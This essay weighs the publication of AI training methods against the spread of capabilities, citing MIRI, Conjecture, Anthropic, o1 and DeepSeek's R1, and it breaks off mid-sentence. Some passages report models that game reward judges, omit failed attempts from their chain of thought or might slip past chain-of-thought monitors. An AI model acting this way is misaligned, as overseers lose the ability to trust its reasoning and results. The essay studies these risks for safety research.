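# Publishing new AI training methods: gains for safety research and the spread of capabilities

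## What can be disclosed, and the two arguments about disclosing it

A training method specifies an AI model's architecture, data and objective, and the order of the training steps. A company that finds a new method can publish it, share it privately with a few outsiders or keep it secret. People who work on AI safety disagree about which is best. Publication lets researchers outside the company study a new kind of model early, but it also gives the method to other developers, some of whom may be careless or mean harm.

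### How a developer makes a language model

Most of the dispute concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The numbers that record those strengths are called weights. Developers train the network by showing it examples and adjusting the weights to reduce errors in its output.

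The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than thirty countries and international bodies, describes how developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict what comes next in an immense collection of text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant. Fine-tuning trains the base model further on smaller, chosen sets of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates many answers and the developer adjusts its weights towards those that score well. The scores can come from people marking the replies they prefer, or from a program that checks whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs.

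Developers train reasoning models by having a program score their answers. The model gets a mathematics problem with a known answer and attempts it many times, writing out its working before each reply. The program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the kinds of working that ended in right answers more likely. In the basic version of the method, nobody scores the working itself, which is called the chain of thought. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the chain of thought with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without this training answered "sugar cube" and defended that answer line by line. A reasoning model listed pencil, coffee beans and candle as candidates, compared them with the clues, and answered correctly.

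RL on reasoning is the usual example of a new paradigm, a training method that changes what models can do or how they work, so that earlier safety findings may no longer hold. It changed where gains in ability came from. For a decade they had come mostly from bigger training runs, and lawmakers wrote their rules on that basis. Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the EU's AI Act presumes a model to be risky above a fixed amount of training compute (processing power), a test that may miss abilities gained by other means. RL on reasoning also changed what shapes the model. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that under the older approach, nearly all the pressure on a model came from text that people had written or judged. Scoring by outcome does not tie the model to human text in this way.

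A cleaner dataset would not usually count as a new paradigm. Whether a method counts is a matter of judgement, though, and a company may not know until somebody has tested the resulting models.

### Degrees of disclosure

A company can disclose a training method to different degrees. It can reveal that the method works, the idea behind it, the full recipe with its settings and sequence of steps, or the code and data as well. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) describes openness more generally as "not a binary variable, but a vector with multiple dimensions".

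Releasing a model's weights is separate from publishing the method used to train it. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without knowing how the company made it. Meta, for example, released the weights of its Llama models and the code for running them, but not the code for training them. People often call such models "open source", which is one reason the two kinds of release get confused. A company can also publish a complete training recipe and keep the model to itself.

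An example shows the difference. Suppose a laboratory makes a model much better at finding faults in software by rewarding it only for faults that a program can confirm, and the new model tends to leave its failed attempts out of its chain of thought.

| What the laboratory releases | What a safety researcher can do with it | What a rival developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The news that a new method works | Ask which older tests might no longer apply, with nothing to try them on | Move staff and chips to the problem, knowing that a solution exists |
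| The idea (reward confirmed faults only) | Try a rough version on a small model | Skip the search for the idea, but still hunt for settings that work |
| The full recipe | Retrain a small model step by step and see when the omissions begin | Repeat the result without paying for the failed experiments, given enough chips |
| Code and data | Change one ingredient at a time to find which one causes the omissions | Start a training run almost at once |
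| The weights alone | Measure the omissions and look inside the model, but only guess at their cause | Use the model, strip out its safeguards and train other models on its outputs, but learn little about building the next one |

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) supports the researcher's column. It examines what scientists can validly conclude at each level of access. Scientists who can reach a model only through the company's interface can show that some behaviour exists, but not much more. The company may change the model without notice. On one test of recognising prime numbers, scores differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Scientists also cannot separate the model from the filters and hidden instructions around it. Downloadable weights remove both obstacles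 and expose the model's internal states. But to learn why training produced a behaviour, researchers often need the data, the training code or saved copies from partway through training.

Each of these releases is hard to undo. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company cannot recall released weights, and the same is true of an idea that competitors have read. Some knowledge also gets out whatever the company decides. Staff take ideas with them when they change jobs, and a developer can copy some of a closed model's abilities through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) without learning the method behind them.

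### The argument for disclosure

1. New training methods can make earlier safety findings unreliable.
2. Outside researchers, those who do not work for the laboratory that made the model, can study only what they can see or rebuild.
3. When they can study a new method, their findings reach developers in time to affect how those developers build and release models.

Therefore, the argument runs, publishing a new method makes AI development safer than keeping it secret.

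*ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on repairing the safety behaviour of reasoning models, directly supports the claim about old findings. It observes that training a model to reason can weaken its earlier safety training, and cites previous work in which better reasoning went with worse safety. A deeper change concerns monitorability, or how far a reader of the chain of thought can tell what actually drove the model's answer. Korbak and colleagues report that misbehaving models often state their plans outright, with phrases like "Let's hack", so an automated monitor can catch them. This works partly because the transformer, the architecture of nearly all leading models, has to use the written text as working memory for long reasoning. A different architecture could remove that need, for instance one with recurrent depth, which passes data through the same layers several times before writing each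 word. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind name the same danger in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), although they found the leading models they tested highly monitorable. An outsider who did not know that the architecture had changed in this way might go on trusting the monitor.

New paradigms can also help safety research. Chains of thought became more informative when developers began training models to reason, because the basic form of that training put no direct pressure on the written reasoning to look good. Whether a new paradigm helps or hurts, someone has to redo the old tests.

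Bostrom gives two reasons for outsiders to work on safety. Developers fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because a model's poor performance soon becomes obvious. Safety is also a public good, which outsiders may have more reason to work on than a company does. But he acknowledges that secrecy stops outsiders from improving a system's capabilities as well as its safety, so the two effects seem at first to cancel out. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo considers what would happen if a company secretly built artificial general intelligence (a system at least as good as the best human experts at every mental task). He expects that a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether it was trustworthy, and estimates that openness would put 10 to 1,000 times more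 brainpower on the problem.

Kokotajlo's remedy, however, is monitored access for at least ten thousand outside researchers and public reports on capabilities and safety. A company could provide both without publishing its training recipe. By Michaelov and colleagues' analysis, such access would still leave many questions about causes unanswered, so how much the recipe adds depends on what the researchers want to know.

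The claim about timing has the least evidence behind it. The paper by Korbak and colleagues, which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, urges developers to weigh monitorability when they decide whether to train or release a model, so the findings at least have readers at those companies. But outsiders start late. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that a leading company typically announces a new capability three to nine months after first having it. Publication can take longer still. The forum post *on closed door safety research* cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. By the time outsiders have finished a study, the company may have moved on to another method.

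### The argument against disclosure

1. Not knowing the best methods really does hold followers back. (A follower is a developer behind the frontier that advances partly by its own research and partly by capability diffusion, the spread of abilities from whoever had them first.)
2. Some followers are careless, spending little on safety, and some are hostile, intending harm or serving an adversary.
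3. When followers speed up, the leader has less time for safety work.

Therefore publishing a new method makes AI development more dangerous, even if the laboratory that publishes it is a responsible one.

How much methods hold followers back can be partly measured. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They split each score into the effects of training compute, progress common to all developers, the developer's own advantage, and a remainder specific to the model. They estimated that ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%, and that compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The compute used to train the top models had grown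 roughly 5,000-fold. Common progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, which is about a quarter as large on the study's logarithmic scale.

Some developers got results that small developers would have needed up to 61 times as much compute to match. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold. Judging by these figures, a published method would not bring a poorly funded developer to the frontier, but it could give that developer abilities that were recently at the frontier, which may be enough for someone who intends harm.

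The figures only partly answer the question. A developer's advantage includes good data and skilled engineers, which no paper can provide. The study's data also end when reasoning models were only months old, and its formula for compute probably misses much of the compute developers use for RL. One new paradigm could help a follower far more than the average flow of shared improvements.

Secrecy may also only delay followers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with less compute catch up, allows that secret innovations could slow them substantially, but finds that they still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared. Followers may also discover the method independently. A delay is enough for the argument against disclosure, provided that the leader uses the extra time. Theft is a bigger problem for that argument, because a hostile developer can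 then have an unpublished method that outside researchers lack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that governments and developers will have to restrict what researchers publish about training, and warns that protecting such secrets from thieves is probably more neglected than protecting model weights.

The concern about bad actors predates today's chatbots. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) warned that sharing every new algorithm by default gives malicious actors better tools, and asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold publication. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had gone further in an early email reproduced by Willison (2024). He argued that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe systems were harder to build than unsafe ones, open-sourcing everything would "make it easy for someone unscrupulous" with enough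 hardware to build an unsafe one.

Publication adds competitors near the frontier, and Bostrom observed that the more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each had a one-in-ten chance of doing so, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be 27% with three competitors and 65% with ten. The one-in-ten figure is made up, and real developers' choices are not independent because they watch one another, but it is clear enough that more competitors raise the risk.

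Bostrom also gives the clearest account of the lost time. A developer with a working system may need six more months to design and test ways of controlling it. With a long lead it can take the six months, but with rivals close behind, stopping may simply mean that a less careful developer gets there first. Likewise, a developer can adopt a safety measure that makes its system slower or weaker only if it is well ahead. Kokotajlo used to believe that openness was harmful for this sort of reason, but he now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever the leader announces. If so, news of a breakthrough does little to shorten the leader's lead, although a usable recipe could still save its rivals months of work.

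Both sides cite R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with open weights and a paper on its training. Four months earlier, OpenAI had introduced its own reasoning model, o1, and kept the method to itself. Supporters of disclosure point out that R1 gave outside researchers a strong reasoning model and an account of how to make one. Opponents object that DeepSeek had caught up with o1 on a number of benchmarks and then published its method for everyone else to use.

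## Earlier theories of publication, and safety organisations that chose not to publish

The argument over R1 had a precedent in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but held back the weights of its larger versions. It feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and described this as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker first and the public later. OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security. A team at the University of Washington built a model called Grover to write disinformation and published the code, arguing that defenders need to understand an attack. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that a malicious group could do it too, and concluded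 that holding back the weights achieved nothing.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought that AI researchers were too quick to borrow ideas about disclosure from software security. Disclosing software flaws often works well, but for reasons that may not apply to AI.

### Who gains more from a publication

In international relations, the offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Shevlane and Dafoe apply the idea to knowledge. Publishing a paper makes misuse worse if it helps people who want to misuse a technology more than it helps people trying to stop them.

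How much attackers gain from a publication depends partly on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another. Researchers often argue that their own paper changes nothing because another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to disregard this argument, since any group could make it. Instead, each group should ask which decision it would want the whole field to make.

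Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Some never read scientific papers, or lack the money and experience needed to apply them. Others can use defensive work to help their attacks, for example by studying a detector of fake text to learn how to evade it.

Publication therefore helps actors of moderate ability most, since they can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone", and its limits depend on what the researchers release. An insight that only a few people could have had is useful even to strong rivals, while ready-made code for breaking into a computer is useful to a novice. With an AI paper, strong developers mostly need the idea, since they can write their own code. Weaker ones need the code, and those who cannot afford a training run need the weights.

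Defenders' gain from publication depends on the same factors, and also on how many people start looking for a solution after reading the paper, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. Defenders gain a lot when a software flaw is published, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw unaided, so keeping it secret gives little protection.

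In other fields, publication can help attackers more than defenders. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The imbalance is greater in nuclear engineering, where a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge could help someone make a weapon but would not help anyone defend against one.

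Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse often resembles flaws in locks, which are hard to fix, more than flaws in software, which can be patched. Criminals have used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, exploiting the fact that people recognise one another by voice. Nobody can patch that, and few would want to. Detectors are only a partial defence. When the Grover team filtered the model's articles through its own detector, the ones that got past were harder to catch. Checking telephone calls for artificial voices might mean monitoring everyone's calls and putting up with false alarms. The defenders are also often companies such as Facebook, whose researchers could probably have reached the same insight without the published paper.

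Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They don't count the other benefits of open science, so a paper could be bad for security and still worth publishing. They also advise judging a whole line of research rather than a single paper. For example, some critics had dismissed the danger of GPT-2 because its text was hard to steer, but later models had already begun to fix that.

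### Applying the framework to a misaligned model

All of this concerns deliberate misuse. Arguments for disclosing new training methods more often concern misalignment, in which a developer trains a model that pursues goals nobody intended. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest in an appendix that their framework also covers unintended harm, with negligent users in place of attackers. The last column below applies their questions to a new training method whose models turn out to be misaligned.

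| Question | Software flaw | Voice fraud | Method that produces misaligned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the dangerous party get the knowledge anyway? | Quite likely, because flaws are plentiful | Seldom through its own research | Strong followers might; weaker ones would wait for someone to publish |
| Can it use the knowledge? | Yes, sometimes with no skill at all | Yes, once someone releases a tool | Only with enough chips and engineers |
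| Do defenders need the publication? | Yes, to write a patch | Less, if large companies can work it out | Yes, if they work outside the laboratory |
| Does a solution exist? | Usually | Only in part | Nobody knows until someone studies the models |
| Will the solution spread? | Quickly, by automatic update | Slowly, because people must change their habits | Quickly if it is cheap, since few developers train such models; perhaps never if it makes models worse |

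The main reason for caution about misuse largely doesn't apply to misalignment. Shevlane and Dafoe worried about social habits that nobody can patch, but a misaligned model is a defect in the technology, and they point out that researchers can work on the technology itself. Unlike a fraudster, a careless developer would also welcome a cheap remedy, since few companies want to sell a coding assistant that hides its mistakes.

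Shevlane and Dafoe's framework fits misalignment less well because its baseline assumes that, without publication, the dangerous party lacks the knowledge unless it finds another source. With misalignment, that party may be the laboratory that invented the method. In that case, secrecy prevents other developers from copying a flawed method, but leaves the original model with the people most inclined to think it is fine.

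Delay also matters more for misaligned models than for software flaws. A software patch that comes a month late still protects most users, but a late remedy for a misaligned model may be useless if the model has already done something irreversible. While outside researchers look for the remedy, followers in the Goldilocks zone are training larger models with the same method. So for misalignment the framework does not settle whether to publish, because the answer depends on whether researchers can find and spread a remedy before followers build something dangerous, which will differ from one method to another.

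### Openness in the short run and the long run

Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness starts from competition among developers and reaches different conclusions for the short and medium run. He thinks openness is good in the short run, because one person's use of an algorithm doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so sharing spreads existing techniques at almost no cost. The medium-run effects are less clear. A rule that forced companies to share their ideas might reduce investment in research, because they would profit less from each idea, but it would also keep them from duplicating one another's work. Bostrom expects that AI would probably progress faster if a single laboratory chose to share more than its commercial interest required.

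In the long run, the same diffusion takes away the leader's time for safety work. If everyone has the same algorithms, only chips and data separate the leading developers from the rest, and more developers end up close to the frontier. Bostrom adds that safety research is likely to be fairly open in any case, so a general move towards openness would speed up capabilities research more. This is a good argument against the view that openness automatically favours safety. The argument is weaker for a new paradigm, because safety researchers who can read one another's papers still cannot study a method that its inventor has kept secret.

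Openness could also make AI systems more alike. Some people hope that many competing systems would keep one another in check, but Bostrom replies that systems built from the same code could all have the same fault. Publishing a method with an undiscovered flaw would spread the flaw too, but it would also give more people a chance to find it.

How much weight the long run deserves depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a reason to want advanced AI sooner, if it would greatly extend lives. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations will care more about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. Bostrom thinks a tighter race is a serious drawback from that point of view. But openness makes it less likely that one small group will control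 advanced AI. Krakovna (2016), responding to the debate in *Clopen AI*, called the fear of such concentrated power justified.

Bostrom's compromise is for laboratories to be open at first and close as advanced AI approaches. Ideas published long before advanced AI arrives would have spread by then anyway, so publishing them has little downside. However, a laboratory that can close whenever it likes cannot convincingly promise to share the benefits of AI later. Somebody must also decide when to close. When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences.

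He makes an exception for safety techniques, which he thinks developers should share at any stage, as long as doing so does not reveal too much else. Organisations that tried to apply this condition found it difficult.

### Computer security's case against secrecy

Security experts have long distrusted "security by obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy stole its design. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) think that AI developers can learn from what has happened since.

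Critics of security through secrecy accept that hiding a design makes an attack harder. They object to relying on secrecy because a hidden system still has its flaws, and secrecy keeps away the people who might have reported them. The US standards agency NIST chooses encryption methods through public competitions in which every candidate must reveal its full design, so that anyone can try to break it. Anonymised data is another example. Organisations used to remove the names from sensitive records, including people's Netflix viewing histories, and post them online. Some experts had doubts, but practice changed only after researchers publicly re-identified people in the data. Researchers also developed differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what a published statistic reveals about any one person.

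Much of this does not transfer to training methods. Kerckhoffs's principle works because a cipher has a key, so the designer can publish everything else and messages stay secret. A training method has no key, and a company that hides its method is mainly trying to stop others from building a similar system rather than to protect its own from attack. Whether that secrecy works depends on how soon rivals find the method themselves.

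The argument about outside scrutiny applies to AI much better. If the worry is that a new method produces deceptive models, it helps to have more people testing those models. Hall and colleagues mention the security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the flaws they find. In AI, studying a method can also require expensive training runs.

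Hall and colleagues see two limits to the comparison with security. A published scoring rule may become useless because people learn to game it, and they know of no good equivalent in security. Security also has no equivalent of the fear that spreading a technology could threaten humanity's survival. They mention a suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison, since its weaknesses are also hard to fix. They want disclosure in stages, first to the affected parties and eventually to the public. Shevlane and Dafoe would also allow partial disclosure, so the disagreement is over whether disclosure or secrecy needs to be justified. Security researchers presume that information will come out, while Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI researchers cannot presume that this is safe.

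### MIRI

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular benefit to safety. The *2018 AI Safety Literature Review* (2018), which compared charities for donors, called MIRI the largest group devoted purely to existential risk from AI.

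MIRI withheld the technical details of a research programme it had begun the year before. It was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a neural network's weights. It wanted a method whose results people could understand and direct from the outset. It made this aim and a few general themes public, and continued to publish some of its older mathematical work.

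In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018), MIRI's executive director, gave the reasons for not publishing. He could not tell whether a theory of safe AI would also help people build unsafe AI. It might resemble interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors and so makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster. A theory like that would be harmless to publish. Or it might resemble probability theory, which cannot itself recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to developing the machine learning that can. Soares expected that it could take years to see where an insight led, and thought this called for long delays before publication.

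The possibility of publication also affected the research itself. MIRI's staff reported that they avoided ideas whose implications they had not yet checked, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. Soares also thought outsiders were missing little. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned the ideas into equations. These two reasons would apply even to harmless research, so MIRI's policy was only partly about safety.

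Soares acknowledged that he expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try working with them. It would get less outside criticism, donors would have less information about its work, and other people's research would not benefit from its ideas. The longer it waited to publish, the more likely it was that others would waste time rediscovering its results.

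In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, still had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI said that it was scaling the work back. The predicted trouble with donors had not materialised by then. MIRI described its funding as good and skipped its winter fundraiser. It had also continued to publish some research, including work by Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy. In 2024 MIRI repeated that the research programme behind its nondisclosure policy had largely failed, and said that policy and communications work would probably take priority over research from then on.

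It would be unfair to blame the failure on secrecy, because the project was very ambitious and Soares had warned that most outsiders would see no practical use in it. But the people who proposed the project also judged that it had failed, and other researchers could not easily check their judgement or learn from the mistakes.

The benefit of secrecy is just as hard to establish, because nobody outside MIRI can tell whether the withheld ideas would have helped anyone build a more capable model. Soares said that the danger of publishing mattered less if deep learning was already close to human-level AI. Progress since then has come from larger and better deep learning, so by his reasoning publishing would probably have done less harm than MIRI feared.

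### Conjecture

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. In 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture published its rules for keeping secrets, the *Internal Infohazard Policy*. The policy is narrower than Bostrom's definition and covers information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. Conjecture expected its own safety research to produce such information occasionally.

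Conjecture sorts projects into secret, private and public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, while a private one is open to named groups, such as staff at another safety organisation. Staff should start a project as secret if it could conceivably lead to more capable AI. A private project can become public only if everyone working on it agrees and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approve. A coordinator has access to everything. The company dismisses anyone who leaks on purpose, including senior managers.

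The examples of what to hide include code or a theory that makes training faster, but also the mere fact that Conjecture is using, or is interested in, a technique that is already public. The company is concerned that its interest would draw other people's attention to the technique. Even saying that something works, the lowest degree of disclosure, would break this rule.

Conjecture justified its strictness with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 74%. At 95% each it is 21%, and at 90% only 4%. The percentages are illustrative and people's lapses are not independent, but the calculation explains why Conjecture restricted secrets even among its own staff. It also suggests that larger companies will struggle to keep a training method secret for long.

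Conjecture acknowledged that secrecy has drawbacks. Its policy says that asking many people about a problem "helps a lot", and that nearly all ideas are useful because they prompt other ideas. Many employees socialised with colleagues and would find it hard not to talk about work. Conjecture considered giving such people a confidant who knew a project in outline. It also planned, by default, not to hire people who struggled to keep secrets, which further narrows its choice of researchers.

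Readers who discussed the policy online mostly worried about speed. One thought that outside advisers would take months over decisions that should take days, and that a busy coordinator would delay every request to bring in a collaborator. The same reader doubted that the chief executive could think clearly about strategy if nobody else knew all the secrets. Another noticed that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it, because each of them has to agree. A larger gap is that the policy gives detailed rules about who may know a secret but only a handful of examples of what is dangerous, and otherwise leaves that judgement to the coordinator and project leaders.

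One reader asked for a report after six months, but realised that Conjecture might have trouble writing one without leaking something. The policy remained public, with a copy on Conjecture's website, and the company planned to review it every quarter. But outsiders cannot count the dangerous ideas it kept from spreading or the useful collaborations it prevented, so the policy is more useful as a design for keeping secrets than as evidence that keeping them helps.

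### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with the largest AI companies, so its publication policy affects more of the important frontier research than the policies of MIRI and Conjecture, which were small. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) states that the company generally does not publish capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI better at tasks in general, because it does not want to speed up progress. Its examples include more efficient language models and better reinforcement learning algorithms. Reinforcement learning on reasoning, the method behind o1 and R1, seems to fall into this category.

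Anthropic also held back a model, the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research. It began to release Claude once the gap between the model and those already available to the public had narrowed.

Anthropic did publish two other kinds of work: "alignment science", which tests whether models really behave as intended, and "alignment capabilities", or new ways of training models to be helpful and honest. Bostrom's exception for safety techniques is hard to apply to the second kind. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences supply the scores, made chatbots both better behaved and much better products. Anthropic noted that people in AI safety often argued about whether the technique counted as safety research. The company thought it did, partly because later safety methods built on it.

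A forum thread, *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public)...*, quotes Anthropic as saying that it does not regard any area of research as automatically safe to publish. Anthropic weighs each release's benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI, and has a formal review for difficult cases. This is close to what Shevlane and Dafoe recommended, although outsiders cannot see how Anthropic weighs the two.

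Critics thought that withholding papers mattered little if the company released the models. In the forum discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter believed that Claude had been ahead of other public models when it came out, though perhaps not ahead of other companies' private models, and feared that rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI was speeding up the whole field. The objection has become stronger since then, because Anthropic has released models that it describes as advancing the frontier. Rivals can learn from such a release that something is possible, and they can train their own models on its outputs (distillation).

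Anthropic's secrecy is also hard to reconcile with its reason for working at the frontier. Anthropic argued that large models differ in kind from small ones, and that many serious safety problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. If so, outside researchers limited to smaller models and older methods will miss those problems. Anthropic can reply that its own staff study them and publish the safety findings, but then outsiders have to trust its account of models they cannot reproduce.

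A commercial developer's motive for withholding research is harder to judge than MIRI's. MIRI risked losing donors and recruits by keeping quiet, whereas a commercial developer usually gains from hiding its methods. Hall and colleagues observe that AI companies generally prefer to hide them. Anthropic may be sincere about safety, but a company interested only in profit would withhold much the same research, so Anthropic's motive cannot be inferred from the policy alone.

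The division between safety and capabilities research was still visible in 2026. Anthropic published its safety goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and said it hoped other developers would do the same. It also redacted an assessment by METR, an outside evaluator, to remove evidence about how quickly its models were improving.

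## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1: one method withheld, then published

Reinforcement learning on reasoning offers better evidence about what secrecy achieves than the unpublished work of MIRI and Conjecture. OpenAI announced o1 but withheld its training method, and just over four months later DeepSeek published a method that gave similar results, so we can ask how much OpenAI's secrecy delayed others.

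### What OpenAI said about o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gave test scores as its main evidence. One test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, got 9% of the 2024 problems right with one attempt at each. The preview got 45%, and the full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, got 74%.

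OpenAI explained the improvement in general terms. It had used a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" to train the model to make good use of its chain of thought. Accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to reason before answering. Competitors therefore learned roughly what the method was, that it worked, and that more compute would probably improve the results.

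OpenAI did not name the base model, explain how it scored the attempts, or disclose how many problems and how much compute it used. Several explanations remained plausible. OpenAI might have scored each step of the working, or only the final answer. It might also have combined the model with a search program like those that play chess, which try out many continuations before choosing one. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's own method, that researchers had tried all these approaches without matching o1.

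OpenAI also hid the model's raw chain of thought from users and showed them a summary written by a model instead. It wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning, for example for signs that the model was manipulating the user. It thought monitoring would work only if the model could write freely, so it could not train the chain of thought to follow company policy or to please users. Without that training, the reasoning might contain things that OpenAI did not want users to see. OpenAI listed user experience and "competitive advantage" among the other factors it had weighed. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found it frustrating that developers had to pay for reasoning they could not read.

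The monitoring argument is a good reason not to train the chain of thought to look nice, but a weaker reason to hide it from everyone, since OpenAI could have shown it to outside safety researchers without publishing it. Those researchers could have helped test whether the reasoning was faithful and legible, which OpenAI wrote that monitoring depends on. The commercial motive probably explains more of the secrecy, because rivals could have trained their own models on the raw reasoning.

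One of OpenAI's safety results was also hard to interpret without knowing the training method. OpenAI had taught o1-preview its safety rules and how to reason about them, and reported that the model responded safely to 93% of a difficult set of harmful prompts, up from 71% for GPT-4o. Yet it said that it could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies. Both could be true if, for instance, OpenAI scored only the final answers, but outsiders had no way to check.

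### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with its weights under a licence that lets anyone sell products based on the model or train other models on its outputs (DeepSeek, 2025). The shorter of the paper's two main versions came out with the model. The longer, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, and DeepSeek put much the same text into a revised preprint in January 2026.

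The paper describes two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, both trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples before RL, because it suspected that human examples would stop the model from finding better ways to reason.

DeepSeek used the basic kind of RL on reasoning, in which a program checks the final answer but does not score the reasoning that led to it. The model attempted each question 16 times. A mathematics answer earned 1 if it matched the known answer and 0 if it did not. For a programming problem, the scoring program ran the model's code on a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning in the right place. Each training step covered 32 questions, or 512 attempts, and DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network as the judge for these questions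 because a model in training tends to learn how to get higher scores from such a judge without giving better answers, which is called reward hacking.

DeepSeek turned these scores into adjustments to the weights with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which its researchers had already published in 2024. GRPO compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. If there are *G* attempts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*<sub>G</sub>, the "advantage" of attempt *i* is its distance from the average, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the rewards are):

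$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model makes four attempts, which score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. Training then makes the two correct attempts more likely and the two wrong ones less likely.

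If only one of the four attempts had been right, its advantage would have been about +1.7 and the others' about −0.6, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all four had failed, they would all have matched the average, and the model would have learned nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that can already solve hard problems sometimes. Guo and colleagues think V3-Base could do this because its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics, code and written reasoning.

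The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, also limits how far the model can change:

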